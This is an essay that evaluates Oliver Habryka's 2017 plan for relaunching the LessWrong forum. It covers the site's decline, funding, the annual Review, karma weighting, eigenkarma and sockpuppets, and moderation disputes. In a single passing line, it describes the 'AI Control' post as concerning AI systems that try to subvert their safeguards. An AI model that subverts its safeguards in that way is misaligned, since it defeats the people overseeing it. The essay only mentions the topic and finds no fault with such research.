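# Oliver Habryka's "LW 2.0 Strategic Overview" (2017) and the relaunch of LessWrong

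## Why the old LessWrong declined, and what a funded team changed

LessWrong is an online forum for writing about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded it in February 2009. Yudkowsky's earlier essays on Overcoming Bias, a group blog shared with the economist Robin Hanson, became the site's first content. Readers call these essays the Sequences. They cover topics including probability, cognitive bias and philosophy, and regular users assumed that anyone joining a discussion had read them. Users post, comment, and vote each other's writing up or down, and they call the resulting points karma.

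By 2016 the forum was nearly dead. In September 2017 Oliver Habryka published a long strategic overview of LessWrong 2.0, the replacement he had spent the previous four months building. Ben Pace ran the project with him, and Matthew Graves, better known on the site as Vaniver, oversaw it part-time. The post diagnoses the old site's problems and describes the new design, and near the end Habryka asks the remaining users whether they think the whole thing is doomed. He mainly argues that for years nobody had the mandate, resources and motivation to fix the site, which left three problems unsolved: good writing sank out of sight, readers could not filter it from the rest, and moderation did not work.

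### The decline in figures

Neglect can explain the old LessWrong's decline only if the neglect came first, so the dates matter. LessWrong's history page puts peak activity in 2011–13, at over 15,000 pageviews a day, and the low point in 2016–17. That peak figure is probably too low, because Issa Rice's *LessWrong analytics February 2009 to January 2017* (2017) gives 52.2 million pageviews for the whole period, an average of about 18,000 a day. It also shows a general decline from early 2012. Ruben Bloom, who did analytics for the new team, found in *Data Analysis of LW* (2019) that most measures peaked around 2011, held steady or slipped a little until 2015, and then fell steeply in 2015–17, a period Bloom called the "Great Decline".

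In a grant application for Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that now runs the site, Habryka wrote that Yudkowsky and colleagues stopped maintaining it around 2012, and that development and moderation tapered off until 2015. He estimated that by 2016 activity was about a quarter of its peak, though he puts that peak in 2015, which doesn't match any of the other counts. Upkeep and traffic therefore began to decline at about the same time, and traffic fell most after upkeep had stopped altogether, which is consistent with the diagnosis.

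Other facts fit this explanation less well. According to the charts in *The Decline of Discussion*, the number of posts in the site's casual section had been falling since 2011, a little before the maintenance lapsed. Around 2013, many core members left for reasons unrelated to software. Many had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and could talk in person. Yudkowsky had enough financial support to concentrate on AI research, and several of the best-known writers wanted their own blogs. Around 2014, one user asked whether a website that teaches people to win at life is bound to lose them once they start to succeed.

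### Three accounts that Habryka set out to answer

The revival effort began with Anna Salamon's *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (2016). Salamon argued that the world faces a deadly puzzle, that the community around LessWrong has a real chance of helping with it, and that to help it must think cumulatively about technical problems in AI safety and everything surrounding them. Cumulative thinking needs a single conversation in which people reply to each other, share concepts, build on earlier arguments and answer objections. That conversation needs a set of posts that everyone can be assumed to have read, which LessWrong used to supply. By 2016 good writing still appeared, but it was spread across many blogs and social networks, and nobody could assume that others had read it.

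This argument explains why the site was worth saving, but not why it failed. Alexandros, a commenter on Salamon's post, put unclear ownership first among the causes. In Alexandros's account, Yudkowsky had set the culture and then left without handing over to a successor, and nobody could tell who owned the site, who moderated it or who was working on it. Alexandros thought part-time contractors were barely better than no team, since having no team would at least invite one to step forward. Alexandros wanted a "benevolent dictator for life", the half-joking term in open-source software for a leader whose decisions are final. Salamon nominated Vaniver, and several users agreed.

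Habryka quoted this approvingly and considered the ownership problem solved. His quotation omits four other causes on Alexandros's list: the ban on politics, which Alexandros said had helped drive the blogger Scott Alexander away; the insistence on hosting all writing on the site itself, which had lost it Robin Hanson; the old code; and a stale brand. The new code and easy cross-posting from outside blogs partly fixed two of these, but the politics norm and the name stayed. Alexandros also wanted something quite different from what Habryka built. He thought a community blog was bound to fail because strong writers enjoy their independence, and he wanted to archive LessWrong in favour of a site that mainly collected links.

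Scott Alexander's account was gloomier. It listed eight causes, and the first three amount to Yudkowsky being hard to replace. Yudkowsky could make decision theory, self-help and metaphysics seem like parts of one philosophy. When other people tried, each topic interested a small group and bored everyone else. Yudkowsky also stayed in the narrow range between obvious and crankish, while most imitators ended up being one or the other and got complaints either way. The subjects also attract cranks. The fourth and fifth causes explain why people felt embarrassed to be seen on the site. Parts of it had become a parody of the site, and the audience mixed accomplished engineers with lonely teenagers who had found their tribe.

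The sixth cause was a norm against politics that nobody had spelled out or enforced, along with one user who gamed the voting system against political opponents. The seventh was the split between Main, for serious posts, and Discussion, for casual ones. Hardly anyone felt confident enough to post in Main, and some of those who did were confident only because they had poor judgment, so nearly everything went into a section that wasn't designed for important posts. The last cause was a loop in which good writers left, newcomers kept arriving, the site's reputation sank, and more good writers left. Alexander warned that revival projects all addressed only this loop and part of the seventh cause, as if the site had merely had bad luck, and that causes one to six would doom them.

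### Habryka's reply

Habryka says one should ask why LessWrong should have succeeded, rather than why it declined, because problems arise on any platform and pile up unless somebody has the authority to fix them and puts in the work. On the old site the fixes were often obvious but hard to make. Adding posts that simply link to an outside article would have taken three weeks of permissions and a new contractor, who would first have had to understand a modified copy of Reddit's software from 2008. With the new code, Habryka could add them in an afternoon. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* reports that almost every developer who tried to work on the old code gave up. Vague promises of rescue did further damage. Habryka lost months waiting for Arbital, a planned platform that he hoped would solve the same problems but that came to nothing.

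Neglect convincingly explains why the problems lasted so long, but it explains the decline less well, because it could explain the death of any forum. The old LessWrong also reached its peak without a dedicated team. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, the 2017 team was the first to work on the site full-time, and only volunteers had worked on it before. Habryka could fairly answer that Yudkowsky supplied the mandate and the motivation in those years. But Yudkowsky also supplied the essays, and it is hard to say whether people came for those or for his leadership.

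To Alexander's complaint about embarrassing posts Habryka replies with an analogy. Ask a typical undergraduate where their field should go, or how to improve society, and the answer will be naive. One told him about a web app that would permanently end political corruption. Nobody concludes that the university has failed, since having bad ideas and hearing why they are bad is how people learn a difficult subject. An intellectual community with a steady flow of new members will always produce a lot of first-year essays. They should be written, then, but not everyone should have to read them. From interviews with top commenters, Habryka put the time it took a newcomer to feel comfortable commenting often at three to six months, and posting often at six to eight. (These were people who stayed. Those who gave up might have told him something else.)

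He then reduces Alexander's first five points to two failures, one of filtering and one of moderation. That seems right for points four and five, since the in-jokes and the teenagers do little harm to anybody's reputation if visitors see mostly the good posts. It is about half right for points two and three. A filter can hide cranks, but it does not make their subjects easier to write about well. And a university that tolerates naive undergraduates also has teachers and exams, which a forum lacks.

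The plan mostly leaves Alexander's first point unaddressed, that nobody but Yudkowsky could make the decision theorist care about the self-help post. Habryka lists writers who he thinks can cover Yudkowsky's range without sounding like cranks, including Alexander and Salamon, but Alexander never said that good writers were lacking. The plan also let readers follow the authors they like, which makes such a site more pleasant to read but divides its audience. That is a problem if the aim is Salamon's single conversation. To offset it, Habryka relied on a shared canon, the body of writing that everybody is expected to know.

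### Rival explanations

JenniferRM, one of several users who replied to the post with their own theories, thought Habryka had missed a major cause. The old site had attracted lazy, insightful, unusual people who liked arguing with each other for fun, and they had gradually left. She attributed some of this to ideologically committed newcomers who pulled the site in other directions, and some to a wider retreat from long arguments on the internet. On this view, the decline came largely from changes in the outside culture that a development team could not reverse.

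Another commenter considered the lack of new writing the most important problem. Writers and readers follow each other, so an empty forum stays empty. Often a single excellent author breaks the deadlock, as Yudkowsky and Alexander had each shown by building a community around their own work. A further commenter concluded that anything that makes posting harder, or makes newcomers feel that their posts will go unseen, could kill the site. This conflicted with Habryka's plan. Because he believed readers were overwhelmed by weak material, new posts would stay off the frontpage, the list every visitor sees, until someone promoted them. These critics thought the site had too little material of any kind.

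### Relaunch, vote and recovery

The open beta began on 20 September 2017 at a temporary address. Habryka promised that when it ended, everyone who had at least 1,000 karma on 13 September could vote on whether the new site should take over lesswrong.com. If they refused, the team would probably archive LessWrong rather than leave it open and unmaintained. The vote opened on 11 March 2018, and the new site got the address, which under the plan required a vote in favour. The result is weak evidence for the diagnosis of the old site's decline, because the voters were its most invested users and the likely alternative was seeing it archived.

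Bloom reported that by May 2019 the number of people posting each month was back to about 75% of its historical level. More new users were voting and viewing than at any earlier time in the site's history, so the relaunch had done more than bring back loyal users. The median post had doubled in length, from about 500 words to about 1,000. Comments remained far below their old volume, though, and the typical user visited on two or three days a month, down from four or five before 2014. When another user posted the graphs in *History of LessWrong* (2018), one reader found it curious that the relaunch had barely changed the numbers. A member of the team replied that the effect was clear on several measures but agreed that it was minor for comments.

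The evidence doesn't fully support anyone's view. Posting recovered under a system that kept most new posts off the frontpage, so the fear that this would reduce the supply of writing looks wrong. The missing comments fit JenniferRM's theory, although Bloom suggested a more ordinary explanation, that people had moved their casual chat to Facebook and similar places.

The larger difficulty is that too much changed at once. Within a few months, the site got a full-time team, new code, new moderation tools, a burst of attention and Yudkowsky's return. At the team's request, he began publishing his book *Inadequate Equilibria* on the new site on 28 October 2017, five weeks into the beta, to draw readers in. Bloom places the turning point in September and October 2017 and links it to both the beta and the book, but graphs smoothed over three months cannot separate their effects. The shortage-of-writing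 theory predicts a recovery led by one famous author, and there is no relaunch without the book for comparison. Rice's data end with a small rise in the weeks after Salamon's post, when the site was still running the old code and the only change was that people were trying to revive it.

In Habryka's defense, somebody had to ask Yudkowsky for the book, and a team with a mandate does that kind of asking. Inkhaven, a residency the same team ran in November 2025, fits this reading. Its 41 writers had to publish every day, and they wrote 212 of that month's 748 LessWrong posts. Their posts averaged 50 karma, against about 28 for the rest. So the shortage of writing may well have been real and have lasted because no one was responsible for fixing it. But Habryka's diagnosis becomes very hard to refute if every rival cause counts as another job that nobody was doing.

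### What the upkeep costs

The project had $90,000 in 2017. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, granted $80,000, and Eric Rogstad, a developer who had helped design the new software, contributed $10,000. The project was legally part of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. In October 2021 the team announced a parent organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure (LessWrong, *Lightcone Infrastructure*, 2021), which later became a charity in its own right. Habryka said Lightcone needed about $2 million for 2026 to carry on as before.

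That is 22 times the 2017 budget, but it covers more than LessWrong. Lightcone also runs Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, and builds websites for other groups, including one for the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. The earlier Lightcone Infrastructure application allows a fairer comparison. It put LessWrong and related online work at $1.4 million a year, still more than 15 times the 2017 budget. About $0.1 million of that was for hosting and software subscriptions, and nearly all the rest was for staff.

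Traffic has also grown. In the same application, Habryka reported that most measures of activity had risen three- to ninefold since 2018. According to Google Analytics, LessWrong had 4.2 million users and 22 million pageviews in 2025, with almost twice as many users as the year before and about 65% more sessions and views. Habryka cautioned that automated visits by AI agents probably make the increase look about twice as large as it was. Even so, 22 million pageviews a year is about 60,000 a day, more than three times the old site's average. It is unclear how much of this growth is due to the team, since public interest in AI rose sharply over the same years and chatbots now send people to the site every day.

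Critics have questioned whether this work needs so much money. Mikhail Samin, who advised against donating, argued that running LessWrong costs far less than Lightcone spends. A donor who had given $100,000 the year before decided not to give again, and imagined one or two people keeping the site in maintenance mode while the rest of the team worked on something new. Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on earlier grants to Lightcone, thought well of LessWrong but found it plausible that extra money has sharply diminishing returns there, because users provide most of a forum's value.

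A Lightcone employee replied to the donor that the team does consider maintenance mode, keeps deciding against it, and often has only one or two core members focused on LessWrong anyway. Habryka wrote in his appeal that the volume of new submissions had more than tripled, and that somebody had to sort through them because much of the new material was AI-written text that broke the site's rules. He also wrote that he did not expect to be willing to run the site on a much smaller budget in the long run, but that is a statement of his intentions and gives donors very little evidence of what the site needs. The critics' strongest evidence is that the recovery Bloom measured began on $90,000.

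Habryka wrote that Lightcone needed at least $1.4 million to survive and that he expected to shut it down if he raised less. Lightcone had less than a month of money in the bank at the time. By June 2026, donors had given $1,457,155 towards the $2 million goal of Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), not counting gifts by other routes such as direct cryptocurrency transfers, so Lightcone cleared the minimum. If the 2017 diagnosis is right that the forum needs a paid team, the risk is permanent, because the forum can lose that team in any year when donations fall short.

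The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, is the closest available comparison. Its operators used LessWrong's freely available code instead of building their own. They later cut their engineering staff, and in June 2026 they announced that they would move the forum off that code. This supports the narrow version of Habryka's claim, that a large custom codebase is an asset only to people who can pay programmers to maintain it. These changes also test the broad version, that a forum without a dedicated team declines, better than the relaunch did. If the EA Forum keeps its writers and readers on simpler software with fewer engineers, the case for running LessWrong cheaply will be much stronger.

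## Preserving good writing: the canon, sequences and the annual Review

Habryka considered the loss of good writing the biggest of his three problems. He wrote that the community could not build on its best ideas of the past five years because it did not know what they were. He could read an excellent discussion on Facebook and forget it within a week. Even if he remembered it, linking to a Facebook comment was awkward, and a thread without a title was hard to bring up with friends. He thought Facebook failed to produce the common knowledge that Salamon's single conversation depends on. By common knowledge he loosely meant ideas that everyone in a discussion can assume the others have read.

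He gave physics as an example of a field that does this well. Physicists publish ideas in journals, and those that turn out to be new, important and true go into textbooks. The next generation learns from those textbooks and writes papers that build on them. The community around LessWrong had Yudkowsky's essays and a collection of Scott Alexander's, but someone who wrote an excellent post in 2017 had no reason to expect that it would be included in any later collection. Habryka compared this to physics with no journals or publishers and a single textbook about ten years old. He wanted good enough posts on the new site to enter the canon, and anyone with a strong enough case against part of it to be able to change or replace that part.

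The analogy leaves out how physicists find out what is true. RobertM, a member of the LessWrong team, concedes in *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025) that experiments can't settle most of the site's questions. Even where users can run experiments, as in machine learning, it is unclear how much the results bear on underlying questions such as whether AI will kill everyone. A forum like this has to rely on its readers' judgment, so it matters a lot how the forum collects that judgment.

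### What the team built

The new frontpage prominently featured *Rationality: A–Z*, the Sequences in book form; *The Codex*, Alexander's collected essays; and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction novel about a Harry who thinks like a scientist. Habryka expected the selection to change, and thought the novel would probably move to a fiction section to make room for newer ideas. The home page later began to highlight newer posts. But the novel became more closely tied to LessWrong, which took over hosting it from the novel's own website. A reader complained in *Why did you trash the old HPMOR.com?* that a forum will never display a book as smoothly.

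Any user could also gather posts, their own or other people's, into a sequence that others could vote and comment on. Habryka wanted to separate writing posts from selecting them, as scientific fields do with their literature. The sequences feature lasted, and alignment researchers used it for their introductory sequences in 2018.

Reading badges were less successful and seem not to have lasted. The site tracked how much of each sequence a user had read, including views on the old site, and anyone who finished one could display a badge beside their username. One commenter suggested quizzes, so that the badge would show understanding. Another had already read everything more than once and did not plan to reread it for a badge. *Benito's Shortform Feed* describes diamonds later added to profile pages, one for each of a user's posts and comments, with gold for posts that moderators had featured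 or that had done well in the annual Review. The diamonds reward good writing rather than the reading that common knowledge depends on.

The canon pages were designed to look like a book, to suggest that contributions would last. Habryka worried that this would scare off rough work, and quoted the essayist Paul Graham on oil paint, which let painters turn a sketch into the finished picture. He had no firm design for a section of short, informal posts, but the team had built such a section by 2019. He also wanted an easier way to turn discussions into posts, as Pace had recently done by hand with a Facebook argument between Yudkowsky and several others. The closest later tool is a form, added in 2024, that imports an outside article so that users can nominate it for the Review. The form helps preserve essays from other people's blogs, but good Facebook threads are still about as easy to lose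 as they were in 2017.

### Harry Potter on the frontpage

The commenter richardbatty thought references to the novel would put off people the site needed, such as psychologists, senior political advisers, national security staff and synthetic biologists, who might take LessWrong for a bizarre subculture. The commenter wanted the team to interview such people before settling the design, and to drop unnecessary in-jokes.

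Habryka replied that people misjudge which kinds of weirdness are harmful, and that online communities much more often fail by being boring. The most popular forums are very odd, and so are religions. Much of LessWrong's oddness came from people thinking hard about how to hold a discussion and then acting on their conclusions. He blamed the effective altruism movement's fear of seeming weird for its lack of interesting new ideas in the preceding years.

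This answers a broader complaint than the one richardbatty made. In a second comment, richardbatty distinguished oddness that comes from the ideas, such as taking human extinction seriously, from oddness that comes from a group of friends liking the same fiction. A site could keep all of its odd ideas and still take the novel off the frontpage. Another user doubted that the two kinds of oddness could be separated so easily, since people rarely become scientists unless they like academic culture.

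The only figures anyone offered came from a user who tracked 14 people, including themselves, who had read at least part of the novel. Three became active in the community, three took some interest in rationality, six showed none, and the user knew nothing about the other two. That is a respectable rate of recruitment for a novel, but the list leaves out people who were put off before they started reading, such as the synthetic biologist who closed the page on seeing Harry Potter.

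### How the annual Review works

For two years the site had no regular way to add good posts to its canon. Moderators featured some new posts, but Raymond Arnold, who worked on the site, thought the bar was not very high. Arnold's *The LessWrong 2018 Review* (2019) quoted Habryka's physics passage and proposed judging posts after a delay, when readers could tell whether an exciting idea had become useful. The team has repeated the Review every winter since.

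The round that began in December 2025 covered posts from 2024 and followed the previous year's rules. Users who had created accounts before 2024 could vote, and anyone could write a review. For about two weeks, voters nominated posts by casting preliminary votes, and posts with at least two positive votes went forward. People then spent a month discussing the posts and writing reviews that explained how a post had helped them or what was wrong with it. Posts with at least one review reached the final vote, which lasted two weeks.

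Each voter had 500 points to allocate. A vote of strength 1 took 1 point, strength 4 took 10 and strength 9 took 45, which fits the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 for a vote of strength *n*. Each extra step took one point more than the step before, so 500 points were enough for fifty votes of strength 4 but only eleven of strength 9. This encourages voters to save their strongest votes for the posts they care about most. The team then weighted the votes by the voters' karma and kept the right to make editorial exceptions.

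Pace's *2018 Review* (2020) and RobertM's *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026) give the figures for the first and most recent rounds.

| | 2018 posts | 2024 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts considered | about 1,500 | 4,826 |
| Posts in the final vote | 75 | 196 with a positive total |
| People who wrote reviews | 39 | 94 |
| Voters | 59 | 363 |
| Posts selected | 41, in print | 50, on the website |

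The number of voters rose partly because the rules loosened. In the first round, only the 430 users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. Users nominated 671 posts from 2024, and 475 of them dropped out before the final list because they had too few votes, no review or a negative total. Reviewers are scarcer than voters, so a good post's survival depends partly on one of about a hundred people finding time to write about it.

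Jameson Quinn's "A voting theory primer for rationalists" tied for 15th place in the first round but was left out of the published top 15. Quinn asked whether there was an unstated tie-breaker, and the team added the post to the list. It later appeared in the printed collection's volume on coordination. Pace estimated that a few moderate votes from two or three people, a change of 10 to 15 points, could move a post about ten places. The primer could easily have finished 25th, though it would probably still have made the collection, which had 41 essays.

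A single voter could have a large effect on a post's ranking. One spent 465 of their 500 points on a vote of −30 against the post "Realism about Rationality". Pace estimated that a vote of that size is enough to push a post down twenty places or more. A ranking near the top is meaningful, but the difference between 20th and 30th place means very little.

Since the round for 2023, the Review has also given critics a permanent place beside winning posts. A review with at least 10 karma appears wherever the site highlights the post, as Arnold explains in *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (2024). "AI Control", a post on keeping AI systems safe even if they try to subvert their safeguards, was one of that round's leading candidates. Readers who skim the list of winners now see John Wentworth's counterargument next to it. This is the closest the site has come to Habryka's idea that a strong objection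 should change the canon, though the objection changes only what appears around the post.

The rules also discourage some criticism. A post needs one review to reach the final vote, so a critic who attacks an unreviewed post helps it to qualify. One commenter proposed that critical reviews should not count towards this requirement. Another wanted an "anti-review" to identify posts that people had loved but that turned out to be false or confused. Someone replied that you could simply compare a post's original karma with its Review result. That would find posts that people no longer admire, but it would miss mistakes that the community still believes.

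### What karma shows about quality

Karma and Review results agree only loosely, and neither measures whether a post is correct. A commenter calculated a correlation of 0.355 for the 2018 posts, or 0.425 without one post that voters had marked down because of its author. Even the higher figure means that karma accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in Review scores. The true correlation may be stronger, since the sample leaves out the hundreds of posts that nobody nominated. But voters had probably read more of the popular posts, which would inflate the correlation.

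This limits what one can conclude from the high karma of the Inkhaven posts. By Lightcone Infrastructure's figures, they made up 28% of that month's posts and earned about 42% of the karma, so they averaged more karma than the other posts. But 41 people publishing daily for thirty days write about 1,230 pieces, and only about one in six appeared on LessWrong. If the residents chose their best work for the site, the posts' average karma would be high even if the residency had taught them nothing. The Review of 2025 posts, due this winter, will show whether people still value any of them a year later.

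### A canon or an archive

Arnold wanted printed books partly because print is hard to correct, which gives authors a reason to tidy their work first. The first set, *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, came out in December 2020 as five pocket-sized volumes for $29. *The Engines of Cognition* followed in 2021 and *The Carving of Reality* in 2023. LessWrong's overview of the Review lists no book for any later round. The site now displays each year's top 50 posts on a web page, each with its own artwork. The cut-off for the books was no more principled than the top 50, since the team had largely gone down the rankings until the books were full, skipping posts that did not suit print.

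The Review has mainly produced a better archive. Seven rounds of fifty posts make 350, too many for anyone to assume that the person they are arguing with has read them all. Physics students learn from textbooks that condense the field's best papers, but the Review selects posts without condensing them.

In February 2025 the team imported the articles of Arbital, the failed platform that Habryka had once waited for, into LessWrong's wiki. They were the nearest thing to a textbook on the site. Many of them explain a single concept in AI alignment or mathematics. Newcomers need such explanations, and collections of prize-winning essays rarely provide them. But Arbital had stopped years earlier, so the import preserved existing work rather than producing a new textbook.

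The site has made less progress on letting people revise the canon. Some authors do rewrite their posts for the Review, as TurnTrout did in 2020 with a post on why AI agents might seek power. But each post is reviewed only once, when it is one or two years old. Arnold hoped in 2019 that later rounds might reconsider old winners, in case the site had its own version of the replication crisis, in which many published scientific findings failed when retested, but the standard process still has no step for this. And because the Review started with posts from 2018, users have never voted on the Sequences in it, although they are the part of the canon that users are most likely to assume others have read.

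## Voting, filtering and moderation

Under the 2017 design, a new post went to its author's own page, which worked like a personal blog. People who subscribed to the author also saw the post on their own frontpages, unless its karma was below a minimum they had set. An author with enough karma could promote the post to the main frontpage for everyone else to see, and a moderator could do so with the author's permission. The frontpage ranked posts by karma and age, using a formula based on that of the technology forum Hacker News, so that even popular posts sank after a while. Moderators also picked about three posts a week for a featured list, which readers could get by email.

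Very few people could promote posts on the old site. Habryka wanted many more users to have that power, so that a good post by an unknown writer would need only one well-regarded reader to notice it.

The featured list survives as the site's "Curated" posts. The frontpage has changed more, with Lightcone Infrastructure adding a feed in 2025 that is intended to show each reader what they want to see from both the archive and new writing. Even Habryka, who reads LessWrong for about two hours a day, had found that the old list of recent discussion didn't show him what he wanted. He wasn't satisfied with the feed either, because it gave him too many old posts and too little current discussion. A personal feed also divides the site's audience, as following favourite authors already did.

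### Weighted votes

All of this filtering depends on votes. Habryka argued that people who regularly have real insights are better at spotting other people's, so their votes should count for more. In his first version, a vote's weight was the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma, so each extra point of weight required five times as much karma. A user with 5 karma had a weight of 1, a user with 125 had 3, and a user with 15,625 had 6.

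A member of the team later said that weighted voting seemed to have helped more than anything else they had worked on for the site. They argued that on most of the internet, whoever turns up when a topic becomes popular dominates the voting, which makes the scores very hard to interpret.

Karma may measure time spent on the site. Viliam, a regular user, suspected that perhaps half of their own karma came from commenting too much with nothing especially insightful to say. The logarithm limits the effect, because halving a user's karma reduces their vote weight by only 0.43.

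LessWrong later introduced separate normal and strong votes. On a computer, users cast a strong vote by holding down the vote button. A help page by LessWrong developer jimrandomh lists the current vote weights, which differ considerably from the original formula.

| Voter's karma | 2017 formula | Normal vote now | Strong vote now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 125 | 3.0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 2 | 6 |
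| 15,625 | 6.0 | 2 | 9 |
| 500,000 | 8.2 | 2 | 16 |

Normal votes now carry nearly equal weight, but strong votes favour veterans more than the 2017 formula did. Above 1,000 karma, doubling your karma adds roughly a point to your strong vote, compared with less than half a point under the old formula. If Viliam is right about time spent, then time spent matters more than it used to, but only in strong votes.

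*Weighted Voting Delenda Est* ("weighted voting must be destroyed") makes a different objection. Even if the big names are right almost all the time, it argues, weighted scores lead everyone to assume that they are always right and that everyone else thinks so too. A reader who notices an exception can't count on others having noticed it. Strong votes are also less anonymous than they look. If you are arguing with a veteran and your comment suddenly loses ten points, you can guess who did it. The team has considered putting names on strong votes, or even making all votes public.

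A single score also mixes up two judgments, whether a comment is worth reading and whether it is correct. In 2017 Habryka was interested in adding a second kind of vote, like Facebook's reactions, but had no design for it. After a voting experiment in *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022), LessWrong announced on 24 June 2022 that all new comment threads would have separate votes for agreement. Agreement votes don't affect karma, so a reader can reward a well-argued comment while marking it as wrong. One user disliked the change because they thought agreement should affect which comments rise to the top. That would be reasonable if the voters were reliably right, but on a forum where experiments can't settle most questions, it seems safer to keep unpopular arguments visible.

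### Eigenkarma and fake accounts

Habryka was also experimenting with eigenkarma, which he took from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's idea of "eigendemocracy". A user's trust depends on how much trusted users upvote them, and those users' trust is calculated the same way. This definition is circular, but it can be solved with linear algebra. Google's PageRank algorithm uses the same approach for web pages, ranking a page highly if highly ranked pages link to it.

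On a hypothetical site with three users, A gives all their upvotes to B, B splits theirs equally between A and C, and C gives all theirs to A. At each step, every user passes all their trust to the people they upvote. However the trust is divided at the start, the shares settle at 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. They then stay the same because B gets A's 0.4, C gets half of B's 0.4, and A gets the other half plus C's 0.2.

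Suppose somebody adds two sockpuppets that upvote only each other, so any trust they have stays with them. PageRank handles such closed loops by taking a share of everyone's trust at each step, typically 15%, and redistributing it. If that share is split equally among all five accounts, the sockpuppets end up with 0.4 of the total, because they are two of the five accounts. Somebody with 27 sockpuppets would end up with 0.9. But if the 15% goes only to A, the sockpuppets lose some of their trust at each step and get none back, so they end up with nothing.

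One commenter on Habryka's post wanted the second arrangement, with trust starting from a few accounts that the site's administrators would name. The commenter said that if this seemed unfair, the team should give up on fairness, because anyone who can create more accounts can easily exploit a system that treats all accounts alike.

Ilya Shpitser, another commenter, predicted that eigenkarma would fail because communities are excellent at colluding. He said that PageRank had stopped working once websites had a reason to game it, and that Google's real strength was a secret algorithm that people constantly adjusted to defeat cheats. A former Google employee recalled that the company had basically stopped using PageRank even a decade earlier. Somebody else replied that LessWrong could keep adjusting its system too, since it had fewer resources than Google but also faced fewer attackers.

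The invented site shows why both sides had a point. Rooting trust in A shuts out sockpuppets that no real user upvotes. But if one of them posts something decent and A gives it a tenth of A's upvotes, the pair ends up with about 0.21 of all trust, more than C has, because trust that enters their loop leaves slowly. An attacker only needs to fool A occasionally, and catching that takes a person looking at the pattern of votes.

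Vaniver doubted that complicated voting schemes were worth building, arguing that having votes at all brings a huge benefit, simple weighting adds a little, and complicated schemes add hardly anything. Vaniver expected eigenkarma scores to correlate with simple weighted scores at 0.95 or more. Said Achmiz, a user who wanted no karma at all, argued that people will rely on a number because it is so easy to use, even where a vaguer signal, such as knowing whose judgment to trust, is far more accurate.

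LessWrong seems never to have adopted eigenkarma, since a vote's strength still depends on the voter's total karma. *EigenKarma trust at scale* describes a prototype that volunteers outside the team built. Instead of a global score, it shows each user the karma that their own network of trusted users would assign to other people, so strangers can't raise their standing with fake upvotes from sockpuppet accounts. But a site that wants everyone to have read the same important posts still needs a shared ranking.

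### Moderators and authors

On the old site, moderators could not stop one user from using sockpuppets to vote against political opponents. Habryka and Arnold were building tools that would let them cancel a user's past and future votes, see who had upvoted a post, and check the IP address behind an account. By 2025 votes were anonymous even to administrators, except during investigations of mass downvoting, sockpuppets or other serious abuse.

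Habryka wanted moderators to shape the culture as well as deal with trolls. He planned a group called the "Sunshine Regiment", after a student army in the Harry Potter novel, whose members could temporarily suspend comment threads, promote good writing, and post official comments in a distinct font. Pace was working on norms that would encourage people to summarise and archive good discussions. These plans spread small powers fairly widely but left serious decisions to the site's leaders. Habryka later described the site's moderation standard as a unilateral dictatorship by the head administrator.

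The blogger Ozymandias told the team that posting would be unpleasant without a way to ban commenters who made them feel scared and defensive. In 2018, *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* announced that authors with enough karma could ban people from commenting on their posts. The team thought of the result as an archipelago, with different norms on different authors' pages.

Arnold defended this by arguing that writing for the site has to be fun, and that some commenters are unbearable to one author but harmless to another. But an author can also block the critics most likely to find a mistake. Arnold worried most about posts that try to set norms for the whole site, and wanted everyone to be able to comment on those. One such post had claimed to set out the basics of rational discussion while its author was blocking a prominent critic.

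A moderator has to approve new users before their writing can appear without review, and enough downvotes can trigger a limit on how often someone posts. In 2017 Habryka wanted naive first essays to appear where few people would see them, but some now never appear at all.

### The ban on Said Achmiz

The hardest cases involve people who mostly follow the rules. In August 2025 Habryka gave a three-year ban to Achmiz, the user who had opposed karma, and explained the decision in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025). Achmiz had built both GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, and a website for reading the Sequences. Habryka said that this work had very substantially raised the threshold for banning him, but moderators had received more complaints about him than about almost anyone else.

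Habryka described a pattern in which Achmiz would ask an author for an example or a definition, the author would write a long answer, and Achmiz would dismiss it. After a few rounds the author would give up, and perhaps never post again. Habryka guessed that answering a critical comment properly takes about five times as long as writing one. Authors could have ignored the questions, but Achmiz maintained that they were always obliged to reply and that readers should take silence as a sign of ignorance.

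Habryka thought the voting system made this worse. He believed that three replies into an argument, the only people still voting were mostly moderators and a few very active users, many with powerful votes. An author could easily mistake the resulting scores for the opinion of the whole site. He admitted that he didn't look at voting data and wasn't sure this was happening.

Milder measures had not worked. Moderators first warned Achmiz around 2017, and four of the later arguments about his behaviour totalled roughly 190,000 words. One team member suggested offering him between $10,000 and $100,000 to change his commenting style or comment less. In 2023 Arnold limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. Habryka thought Achmiz improved for a while and then went back to attacking authors who blocked people. In July 2025 an author blocked Achmiz, and he and others called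 the author a coward.

Habryka defended such a long ban with an argument from the economics of crime. If offenders are caught only one time in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times what they gain to deter them. Veiled aggression is harder to prove than open insults, so he thought it needed a harsher punishment. This is the weakest part of his case. The calculation holds only if moderators punish the right people, and they are most likely to make mistakes when the offence is hard to prove.

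The longest objection, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), comes from a friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 posts for the site. The friend points out that Habryka rarely asks whether Achmiz's criticisms were correct. In one of Habryka's examples, an author claimed that a post about yeast had taught readers enough to make hard cider from apples. Achmiz replied with cider-making instructions that included a warning that naive methods give poor results. That criticism is relevant, and it is hard to see how a forum can force people to get their arguments right without comments like it.

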